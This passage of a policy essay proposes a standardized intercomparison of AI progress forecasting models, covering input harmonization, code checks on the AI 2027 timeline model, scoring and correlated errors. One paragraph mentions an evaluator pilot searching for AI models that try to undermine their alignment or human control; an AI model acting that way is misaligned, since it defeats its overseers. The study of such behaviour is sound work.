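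Strict checks can also lead teams to adjust their models until they pass, and a pass obtained this way is less informative than a failure by the unadjusted model. GATE's planner invests so much that the model would fail any check on current spending, but its developers could add bottlenecks until it passed. Potlogea and Ho point out that the more bottlenecks they add to make GATE's results less extreme, the more they may be forcing it to give a particular outcome.

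The convener should admit any team that can supply working code or complete equations, reproduce its own published result and report the required quantities. The convener would label implausible results but keep them in the dataset. Small teams may need help to meet these conditions. For example, IAMC's *National scenarios* call offers to process the data of teams that can't put it into the required format themselves.

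### What a team risks and what it gains

For most teams, the main cost is staff time. With three compute paths, the design in the previous section has at least six runs. If each run takes two weeks, including checks and documentation, six runs take a team 12 weeks. Ten teams would spend about two and a half working years, or roughly $625,000 at $250,000 a year. These figures are illustrative, but the total is small for this field. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

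The amount of work would vary greatly between teams. Kwa could probably complete his six runs in a day or two, while GATE's developers would have to match each compute path by trial and error. The convener should therefore pay each team according to the work required.

Money matters most to teams outside the well-funded groups. Ye and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* that their program to build global automation models was unfunded and that they were looking for grants. If teams had to fund their own participation, as some did in the Energy Modeling Forum, the comparison would overrepresent work that wealthy funders already support.

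A team may also fear that its results will be outliers, especially in the runs with common inputs, where different input assumptions can't explain the gap. The convener can reduce this fear by publishing each team's explanation next to its results. Some modelers need little persuasion. Potlogea and Ho, for example, published GATE's $25 trillion investment figure themselves.

Teams may find it harder to accept losing a distinctive headline. Journalists can easily report that a model predicts 30 percent growth or an Automated Coder in 2028. After an intercomparison, they might report only the range across all models, or a less dramatic result from a run whose inputs the team doesn't believe. The convener can't prevent this, but it can publish each team's best-guess runs under the team's name and label the other runs as tests.

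In return, the convener can offer co-authorship and a dataset that other researchers cite. The Scenario Compass Initiative has useful rules for this. Teams keep all rights to their data and can ask to keep it private until a journal accepts their paper, and anyone who uses the public version must credit them. The convener could also give participants early access to the shared inputs, such as a cleaned series for compute or revenue. Everyone else should get those inputs when the results are published, or participants would have a lasting advantage.

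Climate modelers have another reason to participate, because IPCC authors may use their results. Submitting results to a scenario database doesn't guarantee this, and according to the Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7*, the IPCC aims to assess all peer-reviewed scenario studies whether or not their data are in a database. But submission makes the results much easier to find and use. An AI exercise would attract more teams if a body such as the IMF or a finance ministry agreed in advance to consider the results in its planning.

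### Running a model without its team

Organizers can still include a public model if its team declines to take part. Anyone can run GATE on Epoch AI's website. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the mathematics of Davidson's 2023 model in one place, and Kwa's equations are short enough to program in an afternoon.

The convener would have to reproduce the team's published result before changing anything, because a paper can contain misprints, as Jones and Tonetti's March draft appears to. The convener should also send its version to the team for correction and label the results as its own runs. It couldn't report a best guess for the team, because published default settings may be out of date, like Davidson's, or may never have reflected what the modelers believed.

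Running public models without their teams would give teams less reason to refuse, since their models would appear in the comparison anyway and they would have less control over how. But it might also discourage teams from publishing their code. A fair compromise would be to run a public model without its team only if the team had declined, or had not answered within a fixed period, and to print any objection in full.

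### Data from inside the AI companies

Some of the most valuable inputs aren't public. Sarma and colleagues say that the best evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research consists of internal productivity measures, records of code changes and analyses of how research projects progress. A company acting alone has little reason to share this evidence, because competitors could learn from it and regulators might respond. RAND's researchers therefore suggest common reporting formats and perhaps a trusted consortium to hold the data.

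Agreements from late 2026 offer a possible route. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but the company can require redactions. It also names compute and training information as commercially sensitive, which are among the inputs an intercomparison most needs.

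METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic shows what this arrangement can produce. METR published its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Modelers can use the estimate as a shared input but can't check it.

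OpenAI's agreements are less useful for this purpose. On November 16, the company announced work with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that AI models try to undermine their own alignment or human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Neither project is about compute or the pace of research.

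OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes OpenAI's later decision to publish its record of pretraining loss. For forecasters, that dataset may be more useful than the four agreements. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which a convener should copy.

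The procedure behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) would be easier to adapt than either company's agreement. Several AI companies gave METR private information, including trends in their pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. METR designed the process to be repeated regularly. A convener could ask METR to collect a few numbers for the intercomparison in the same way.

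Even rough numbers would help. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, the conflicting estimates of today's coding uplift, 1.2 and 4, give dates about 20 months apart. If METR could publish only a range of 1.5 to 2.5 for the true value, the gap would shrink to 8 months, and the company would have revealed little about how it works.

A company might prefer to let an evaluator run the models on its secret numbers and publish only the results. If a model is simple and public, though, readers could work out the secret numbers from the results. Anyone who knew the doubling time and the target in Kokotajlo's calculation, for example, could recover the company's current uplift from the published date. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to publish a range of dates or a result that combined several companies.

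If METR collected the data, Kwa's model would need special handling, because his colleagues would have seen numbers that other teams hadn't. METR could submit a final version of the model before data collection began, and the convener could give every team the same approved numbers on the same day.

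## How would one round run, and how would its results be tested?

AI forecasts go out of date quickly, so a round has to be short. The AI Futures Project's settings from August 2026 were obsolete by November. A round could take about twelve weeks if the convener settles the protocol beforehand and requires only three runs.

| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Draft protocol | Before the clock starts | The steering group publishes a draft, and teams and outsiders comment |
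| Trial run | Before the clock starts | Two very different models attempt every compulsory run |
| Input freeze | Day 1 | The convener sends all teams the same dated input file |
| Best guesses | Weeks 1–2 | Each team submits a sealed forecast |
| Harmonized runs | Weeks 3–6 | Each team runs a slow and a fast compute path |
| Error checks | Weeks 7–8 | Outsiders test each model's code |
| Discussion | Week 9 | Teams explain the largest gaps between their results |
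| Revised submissions | Weeks 10–11 | Teams correct errors or change their forecasts, and give reasons |
| Publication | Week 12 | The convener releases every version |

The draft protocol lists the results that each model must report, and a trial run then shows whether models can produce them. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) advises anyone planning a comparison to try the experiments on at least one model first. For AI, two would be better: Kwa's model, which takes compute as an input, and GATE, which calculates it. A flaw found during the trial sets two teams back a few days, whereas every team has to start again if it is found in week 6.

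Weather forecasters already pair best guesses with harmonized runs. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of conventional, AI and hybrid weather models from 11 institutions. Each center makes one set of forecasts from its own estimate of the current weather and can make another from the European forecasting center's estimate. Starting from its own estimate, the German weather service's conventional model predicted temperatures in the middle atmosphere less accurately than the European center's model. When both models started from the European estimate, their errors were indistinguishable, which showed that the gap had come from the starting estimates.

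Teams submit their best guesses first, and these stay sealed until everyone has submitted, so that no team can move its forecast toward another's. For the discussion, the analyst picks the pairs of models whose results differ most on identical inputs, and each team explains which of its equations causes the difference. A team that then changes its forecast must say whether it fixed an error, learned something new or was persuaded by another team.

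The convener should also copy WP-MIP's archive rule, under which centers can add new forecasts but nobody can modify old ones. WP-MIP also keeps a public list of problems with the data. In an AI exercise, a result with a bug would stay in the archive next to the corrected one, with a note explaining the difference.

### Compulsory and optional runs

Climate modelers learned to keep the compulsory part of their comparisons small. A panel of scientists designs the main one, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and a project office with full-time staff has supported the panel since 2020. Seven task teams of about a dozen people each have worked on input data, documentation and other matters for the current phase, CMIP7.

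Every climate model has to complete a small core of experiments to enter CMIP, including a simulation of the climate since 1850 and artificial shocks such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In its sixth phase, CMIP also endorsed 22 separate comparisons, each with its own requests. Modeling centers were eager to finish everything in time for the next IPCC assessment, and many came to see the requests as a single enormous one.

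For the seventh phase, the panel slightly enlarged the core but made everything else optional. It drew up a priority list, the Assessment Fast Track, of the experiments most useful for climate assessments. Other comparisons can now keep their own timetables. Dunne and colleagues also recommend that centers first run the scenario with the highest emissions and one of those with the lowest, so that even a center that stops early has covered the range.

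An AI exercise could follow the same plan. Every team would submit a best guess and then run the slowest and fastest compute paths. The path with a sudden jump, the run with common parameters and the run with a mechanism switched off would be optional. At two weeks per run, the three compulsory runs would take six weeks, compared with twelve for all six. Teams could add the optional runs after publication, using the same input file.

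Busy teams will skip the optional runs, even though these best separate the effects of a model's equations from those of its parameters. The convener could do these runs itself for any model with public code.

### Errors in the AI 2027 timeline model

The schedule sets aside two weeks for error checks because published models can contain serious mistakes. The best-documented case is the timeline model behind AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model's equations and code.

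One criticism was about the shape of a curve. The forecasters gave a little under half the weight to a version in which the time horizon's first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. Even infinitely many doublings then take only

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite within four years, wherever it starts. From 15 minutes, it takes 37 months to reach ten working years, the threshold that Lifland used. From 15 nanoseconds, it takes 45 months. An AI with a horizon 60 billion times shorter would therefore be only eight months behind, even before counting any speedup from AI research.

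The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a reasonable defense of the curve, but it means that two of the model's inputs have to change together, and the code let users change one without the other. A convener who harmonized only the starting horizon would have produced meaningless results.

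titotal also found a problem in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research. AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start of the simulation and, with Lifland's settings, 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. Between those points, the code raised the multiplier by equal proportions, so halfway it was

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the part above 1, which gives

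1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

When titotal ran the code's version backward, the multiplier fell to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean AI tools made researchers much slower than they would have been without them. The forecasters accepted that this was a bug. Fixing it delayed the model's median date by nine months.

The forecasters' preferred method had a different problem. Its description showed a curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but the code never used the curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered a date by judgment. They said the curve had informed those judgments, and they clarified the description but denied misrepresenting the code. They also conceded that a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trend didn't come from the model, and they later found a bug in the model themselves. titotal, too, had to retract a claim, that the description left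 out one of the parameters. Modelers therefore need a chance to reply before the convener publishes the checks.

The forecasters paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Together, all the corrections and improvements moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

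titotal and the forecasters still disagree about the model's value. titotal thinks people shouldn't base major decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The forecasters answer that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. The forecasters also decided that they had given accelerating growth too little weight.

A convener doesn't need to settle that argument. The corrections moved the date by 27 months, more than the two-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians in April 2026. Without code checks, readers of a comparison could easily mistake a shift that large for a disagreement about AI.

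Popularity didn't expose the bug either. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. titotal found the problem by running the model in a way its developers hadn't. Five simple checks would catch most errors of this kind:

- Reproduce the team's published result from the submitted code.
- Run the model backward for several years and look for impossible values.
- Enter absurd inputs, such as a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds.
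- Change each input in the written description and confirm that the result changes.
- Redraw every published graph from the code.

The fourth check would have revealed the unused RE-Bench curve within minutes. The third check takes some judgment, because a model can give strange results far outside its intended range and still be useful within it.

It also matters which version of a model is being assessed. Lifland posted an updated model on the website in June 2025 without announcing it, after titotal had written most of the critique of the old one. The forecasters apologized, but readers of the critique had to work out which objections still applied.

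### Tests on frozen data

To test whether a model can predict anything, a team can use only data up to an earlier date, run the model forward from there and compare the result with what happened. Running a model backward can expose a bug, but it doesn't test the model's predictions.

*AIMIP Phase 1* builds this test into its protocol. Developers could train their climate models only on data from 1979 to 2014, and the organizers kept 2015 to 2024 for testing. Each model had to produce five runs, to show how much its results vary by chance. The protocol also barred carbon dioxide as an input, because its concentration rises so steadily that an AI model can infer the date from it and memorize when particular events happened, such as a major El Niño.

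*Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that the eight models typically reproduced average past climate better than a conventional model, and that the best had half its error in quantities such as near-surface air temperature. The models had more trouble with the warming trend, especially in the years kept for testing, and some greatly underestimated it. When the organizers asked for runs in which the whole ocean suddenly warmed by 2 or 4 degrees, the results diverged widely, and some looked physically implausible.

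The clock problem is worse for AI forecasters. Compute, spending, revenue and time horizons have all risen together for years, so a model can fit the past with any of them as the cause of progress.

Modelers choosing equations in 2026 will also remember what happened in 2025, even if the convener removes that year from the data. WP-MIP has a similar problem with AI weather models. Its organizers tested forecasts for 2024 because many of the models had trained on data through 2022, with some later fine-tuning. They expect newer models to train on 2024 data as well, and don't yet know what should replace the test.

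The best substitute is to test old models exactly as published. Davidson fixed the equations of his takeoff model in 2023, before he could know what AI would look like in 2026. A convener could run the model once with his original inputs and once with the compute and algorithmic progress that actually followed. If only the second run matched the AI of 2026, the convener could attribute the first run's error to the inputs rather than the equations. Few models are old enough for this test, but each round that archives its code will add models that can be tested later.

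In his note for METR, Kwa doubted such tests because AI did so little AI research before 2025. The table uses his equations with mid-range values to estimate how little, and assumes that effective compute also grew 13-fold per year before 2026.

| January of | Share of research tasks AI could do | Resulting speedup of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9% | 2% |
| 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| 2026 | 37.5% | 10% |

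A model in which AI contributed nothing to research would have given nearly the same predictions for 2024 and 2025, and nobody can measure software progress accurately enough to detect a difference of 2 or 4 percent. A test on those years can therefore check a team's assumptions about compute and algorithms, but not the feedback that determines how fast takeoff would be.

Kwa's objection is getting weaker as AI does more of the research. With the data frozen in January 2026, the same mid-range values predict a speedup of about 18 percent by November. The AI Futures forecasters estimated 70 percent for Anthropic. A test could detect a difference that large, although the 70 percent estimate covers only one company.

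### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters can test a detailed scenario before the period it covers has ended. The AI Futures Project has compared AI 2027's predictions with events and estimated in August 2026 that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, progress that takes three months in the scenario takes four months in reality.

The forecasters give a range because the answer depends on which metrics they include and how they combine them. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress. They wondered afterwards whether they should have picked a different measure, or left public attention out of the calculation, since it doesn't make AI more capable.

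A made-up example shows how much one such metric can matter. Suppose four metrics of progress are moving at 110, 90, 90 and 80 percent of the predicted pace and a fifth is at zero. The mean of all five is 74 percent and the median is 90 percent. Without the fifth, the mean is 92.5 percent.

Revised estimates of the past also affect the grade. The forecasters now think AI was speeding up research less at the start of the scenario than they assumed when they wrote it. This makes progress on that measure look slow compared with the scenario, even though part of the shortfall was there from the beginning.

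In April, the AI Futures Project had put the pace at roughly 65 percent. The increase since then may reflect faster progress, but the forecasters also dropped some older predictions and began grading public and internal research speedups separately. To separate these effects, someone would have to grade progress at both dates against the same list of predictions.

The choice of metrics matters because the forecasters use the pace of progress to calculate a date. They calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60 percent. Those dates imply that the milestone comes about 20 months after publication in the scenario. On that basis, it would arrive in early 2027 at 90 percent and in late summer 2027 at 70 percent, so the choice of metrics alone can move the date by about six months.

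The protocol should list the metrics and their weights before the round starts, and the independent analyst should do the grading. If a metric turns out to be a poor choice, the analyst can publish a second grade without it but should keep the first.

### Scoring near-term forecasts

Each model in an intercomparison can give probabilities for events in the next six or twelve months, even though most don't come with a detailed story. The Brier score is a simple way to grade these probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

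Kokotajlo's August settings gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November. If the later estimate for Anthropic is right, the score is at least

(1 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.92

which is close to the worst possible. A single bad score proves little, since events with a 4 percent chance should happen one time in 25. The analyst therefore needs many questions over several rounds. Ten questions in the same round are far fewer than ten independent tests, because a surprise in compute would probably affect benchmark scores and revenue as well.

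Scoring can also reward the wrong behavior. In McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues' comparison, the AI model from China's weather service had the lowest temperature errors in forecasts more than seven days ahead because it smoothed away weather patterns that are hard to predict. A forecaster of AI progress graded only on a central estimate would similarly do well by following the trend and never predicting a jump. Scoring full probability distributions reduces this problem.

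Good near-term scores are only weak evidence that a model's long-range forecasts are right, because models that disagree completely about the long run can agree about next year. For example, the steady and accelerating trends from the section on inputs both start here from a 27-hour time horizon that first doubles in 3.6 months.

| Time from the start | Horizon with steady doublings | Horizon with accelerating doublings |
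|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 months | 272 hours | 389 hours |
| 24 months | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |
| 36 months | 28,000 hours | Infinite |

After six months, the predictions differ by about 5 percent, which is too little for a measurement as uncertain as METR's February estimate to separate them. The gap would still be hard to detect after a year. After two years the difference is obvious, but by then both predicted horizons exceed a working year, and a government that had waited for the answer would have little time left to act on it.

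More past data might not help much either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's early measurements, and both fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

A failed near-term forecast is more informative than a successful one. GATE's default run projected 23 percent growth in 2027, and official statistics will show by early 2028 whether that happened. If it didn't, GATE's developers will have to change the default settings or the equations. Acemoglu's estimate is nearly impossible to score this way, because an effect of 0.07 percentage points a year is too small to detect in annual productivity figures. A high score for his forecast would mostly show that nothing dramatic had happened yet.

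### Dated inputs and the length of a round

The first-quarter update of 2026 shows how quickly a forecast can change. In about three months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project lists several reasons. Version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon data showed a faster trend than version 1.0. The forecasters added three newly tested models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

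That last change removes 1.6 doublings. With a constant doubling time, it would shorten the forecast by six to nine months, depending on whether a doubling takes 4 or 5.5 months. That would explain at most about half of an 18-month shift, and most of the rest would come from the new data and the faster trend. The published update doesn't isolate the effect of METR's change of version.

If one team had used the December data and another the April data, their forecasts could have differed by more than a year for that reason alone. The instruction "use METR's time horizons" is therefore too vague. For each number, the input file should give the source, version, download date, unit and margin of error. The convener should issue any change as a new file with a new version number, and never overwrite an old file. CMIP handles its protocol similarly, and keeps every version and the differences between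 them public.

Climate modelers can work with older data. The historical simulations in CMIP's seventh phase end in 2021, because more recent estimates of some emissions are too uncertain. An AI exercise that waited that long for settled data would miss most of the progress it was meant to explain. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows 1.7-fold in a twelve-week round and tenfold in a year. A twelve-week round is therefore tolerable, but the results of a year-long round would describe AI systems that companies had already replaced.

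A full round every quarter would be too much work, though. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates but published its second-quarter update in August, partly because the forecasters needed time to program and document changes to their model. Teams with other jobs would fall behind even sooner.

Two full rounds a year, with a quick rerun halfway between them, would be more realistic. In the rerun, the convener would run each team's archived code on a new input file and change nothing else, so any change in the forecasts would come from the new data. When a team submitted a new model in the next full round, it would first run the old one on the latest file, to separate the effect of its new equations and judgments from that of the new data. Models that can't run without their developers' help would have to skip the rerun or take longer.

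Sometimes a trend will break in the middle of a round, as the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss did in February 2026. The teams should still finish the harmonized runs on the frozen file, since runs on different data can't be compared. They could submit another best guess on a new file, and the convener would publish both.

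## How can agreement among the models mislead, and what guards against it?

When several models predict the same date, readers tend to trust that date more. The extra trust is justified only if the models could have been wrong in different ways. A false consensus is agreement that comes from shared assumptions, data or social pressure instead of independent evidence. It can arise in four ways:

| Source of agreement | Example | How a convener could detect it |
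|---|---|---|
| Common ancestry | *GATE* reuses part of Davidson's model | Change the shared equation in both models |
| Common data | Several teams rely on METR's time horizons | Replace the data with another measure |
| Harmonized inputs | Every team runs the same compute path | Compare the results with the best-guess runs |
| Influence between teams | A team revises its forecast after seeing the others | Compare the sealed first forecasts with the revised ones |

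Harmonized inputs are the easiest to deal with, because the convener imposes them and can label the results as tests. The other three can affect the teams' best guesses, which readers are likely to treat as independent opinions.

### The family tree of the AI models

Most of the capability models descend from two starting points:

- Brain-based forecasts by Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg
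  - Cotra's biological anchors (2020)
    - Davidson's takeoff model (2023)
      - *GATE* (2025)
- METR's time-horizon data (2025)
  - The AI Futures Model (2025)
    - Kwa's model (2026)

Davidson wrote in his report for Open Philanthropy that he was extending Cotra's framework. *GATE* then adopted his gap in effective compute between partial and full automation. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson and *GATE* both estimated the training requirement using Cotra's method.

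If that method gives too low a requirement, all three models predict advanced AI too early. Readers could easily overlook this shared error because the published dates (2050, 2040 and 2034) are so far apart.

Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model. His compute path after 2030 approximates that model's, and he explains in his note for METR that he drew his parameters from other timeline models and from asking around. He concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications." This is useful because it shows that the results don't depend on most of that model's 33 parameters. But it isn't a second piece of evidence for the date, since a mistake in the compute path would affect both models.

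People also connect the two branches. Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, wrote most of the description of Davidson's framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Epoch AI built the website for Davidson's model before it developed GATE. Cotra now works at METR, where Kwa wrote his model. People who read one another's drafts can easily miss the same problems, even if no one copied an answer.

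Some of the growth models also share assumptions. The GATE paper describes its approach to automation as similar to Korinek and Suh's, because in both models AI trained with more compute can automate more complex tasks. The two produced the highest growth forecasts in the first section. At the low end, Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and the IMF all use the same 23 percent figure for where AI pays off. Each extreme therefore has less independent support than it appears to have in a list of forecasts.

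### The same evidence, counted several times

Using the same data is harder to criticize, because every team is right to use the best data available. In the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their Automated Coder dates earlier, partly in response to the same new METR data. An outsider might have thought that each had confirmed the other's view, but if METR's tasks overstate recent progress, both forecasters moved too far.

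Sarma and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a wider set of methods, arguing that consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. Expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates. On Metaculus, for example, the median forecast fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

These methods are less independent than that argument requires. Metaculus users can read the models, and everyone involved has seen the same new AI systems. The shift toward earlier dates may well be correct, since the progress behind it is real, but three methods responding to the same progress don't provide three independent pieces of evidence. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors.

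### How many independent models are there?

A simple formula shows how much correlated errors matter. Suppose N models have errors of the same typical size (standard deviation), and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. A ρ of 0 means that knowing one model's error doesn't help predict another's, while a ρ of 1 means that all the models are wrong by the same amount.

Averaging N forecasts with independent errors divides the variance of the error, which is the square of its typical size, by N. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variance only by the effective number of models:

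N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Eight models with a ρ of 0.6 therefore count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent models. With a ρ of 0.2, they count as about 3.3. The table assumes that each of the eight models has a typical error of five years.

| ρ | Effective number of models | Typical error of the average | Typical gap between earliest and latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.8 years | 14 years |
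| 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 years | 13 years |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.0 years | 9 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.8 years | 4.5 years |

As the correlation rises, the forecasts get closer together while their average gets less accurate. A reader who judged the forecasts by how closely they agreed would therefore put the most trust in the least accurate average.

Adding models of the same kind hardly helps. With a ρ of 0.6, the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many teams join. Replacing one of the eight with an equally accurate model whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises the effective number from 1.5 to 1.9.

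### Estimating ρ before the event

Measuring ρ requires many past forecasts from the same models, with known outcomes. Weather forecasters get new cases every day, but the first Automated Coder will arrive only once, and nobody can calculate a correlation from one error per model. Errors on short-term questions provide some evidence, but models with similar errors about next year may have different errors about the next decade.

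Climate researchers have the same difficulty with forecasts for the end of the century, so they study how the models are related. Knutti and colleagues call this "climate model genealogy" in the title of a paper that *From Many to One* (2021) cites. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) warns that treating models with shared components as independent can give some groups of models too much weight. Earlier studies it cites identified related models by comparing their outputs, while its own method uses published information about the models' structure and shared components.

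The convener of an AI intercomparison could use both approaches. Models that respond in the same way to an artificial jump in compute are probably related, and their code may show why. Similar responses don't prove a shared mistake, though, because two unrelated models may both be right.

The convener can also estimate a minimum for ρ. Suppose that uncertainty about future compute typically moves every model's date by three years, and everything else adds an independent error of four years. Each model's total error is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 years, and the shared part of the variance gives

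ρ = 3² / 5² = 0.36

At that correlation, eight models give as much information as 2.3 independent ones. The convener can find the three-year effect before the event by running the models on different compute paths. Other shared mistakes would raise ρ further.

By the same formula, anyone who says that eight models are worth four independent ones is assuming a ρ of 1/7, or about 0.14. A value that low would be hard to defend for the capability models, which share many equations and datasets and whose developers share many colleagues.

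### Three anchors in one model

In August 2026, Kokotajlo got nearly the same Automated Coder date from all three of the AI Futures Model's anchors (time horizon, coding uplift and revenue). In the AI Futures Project's update, he called this "some reason to be somewhat more confident" and narrowed his forecast slightly.

His main argument was that he hadn't aimed for this result. He guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and the team calculated the results afterwards. He also noted that grading the AI 2027 scenario had led to similar dates.

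The anchors measure different things, so the agreement is some protection against an error in any one measurement. For example, a mistake in how METR times its human professionals wouldn't change what customers pay for AI.

Agreement among the three dates does not protect against an error in the rest of the model. Each anchor helps set the capability level at which AI becomes an Automated Coder. The same equations then convert that level into a date, using the same projections of compute and research staff. Halstead wrote that these projections were somewhat rough and that nobody had updated them since December, although he had come to expect more investment in AI. If he was right about investment, all three dates were too late.

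Kokotajlo also chose the parameters for all three anchors, so the unconscious bias that the forecasters had warned about could have affected them all. The parameters left plenty of room for judgment. For example, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that coding uplift minus one was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In his simple calculation, 3.5 months would have given November 2027 instead of May 2028. Both adjustments are reasonable, but a forecaster with a familiar date in mind might unconsciously make them larger or smaller.

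The closeness of the three dates is a reason to suspect shared errors. Suppose each anchor had an independent error with a typical size of one year. The earliest and latest dates would be about 20 months apart on average, and all three would fall within three months of one another only about 2 percent of the time. Either the anchors are much more accurate than this or they share errors, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

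Later evidence points to shared errors. If the forecasts the team made after METR's October assessment of Anthropic are right, all three anchors gave dates that were too late.

A convener could run a better test by having a different person set the parameters for each anchor, without seeing the other results. Two unrelated models could then convert the three capability levels into dates. If all six dates still agreed, that would be much stronger evidence.

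### One vote for each model

The economist Charles Manski explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that climate ensembles usually contain whichever models the modeling teams choose to submit. The climate scientist Reto Knutti calls this "model democracy." It persists partly because climate scientists have no agreed way to rank the models and so no obvious grounds for leaving any out.

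Climate scientists often average their models' results because the average has matched the past climate better than individual models typically do. Manski points out that this can follow from algebra. Suppose three models predict 2028, 2030 and 2032 for an event that happens in 2040. Their squared errors are 144, 100 and 64, with a mean of about 103. The average forecast, 2030, is ten years off, and one of the models is closer, but its squared error of 100 is still below the mean. Whenever models disagree, the squared error of their average forecast is lower than the mean of their squared errors, even if they are all badly wrong.

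An alternative to giving each model one vote is to weight by family. For example, seven related models with a ρ of 0.6 and one unrelated model count as 1.9 independent models if all eight are weighted equally. They count as 2.4 if the family and the unrelated model each get half the weight.

But this calculation assumes the outsider is as accurate as the others. If its typical error is twice as large, giving it half the weight reduces the effective number to 0.9, so the average is less reliable than any single member of the family.

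Past performance is a poor basis for weights when few outcomes are known. *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (2016) found that weights estimated from a small archive of past forecasts were significantly worse than weights from a large one. It also found that combined forecasts often got worse because useful models received little or no weight. AI forecasters have an even smaller archive. How to group the models into families is also debatable, since GATE belongs with Davidson's model for automation but with Jones and Tonetti's for production.

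Leaving out one family at a time avoids the need for exact weights. The five growth forecasts in the first section have a median of 1.5 percentage points. Without the two that link automation to compute (GATE's and Korinek and Suh's), the median is 0.15. Without the two that use the 23 percent figure (Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's), it is 18. Weighting the families equally would keep the median at 1.5 and hide how much it depends on which families are included.

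### Sealed forecasts, opposed models and dissents

Collecting sealed first forecasts takes almost no effort and lets the organizers measure how far the teams later move toward one another. The movement may be small. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates hasn't narrowed either.

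Sealing also can't remove influence from before the round. Kokotajlo had already deferred to his colleagues when he chose the doubling time for coding uplift. Under the protocol, each team should therefore list the inputs it took from other people's judgment.

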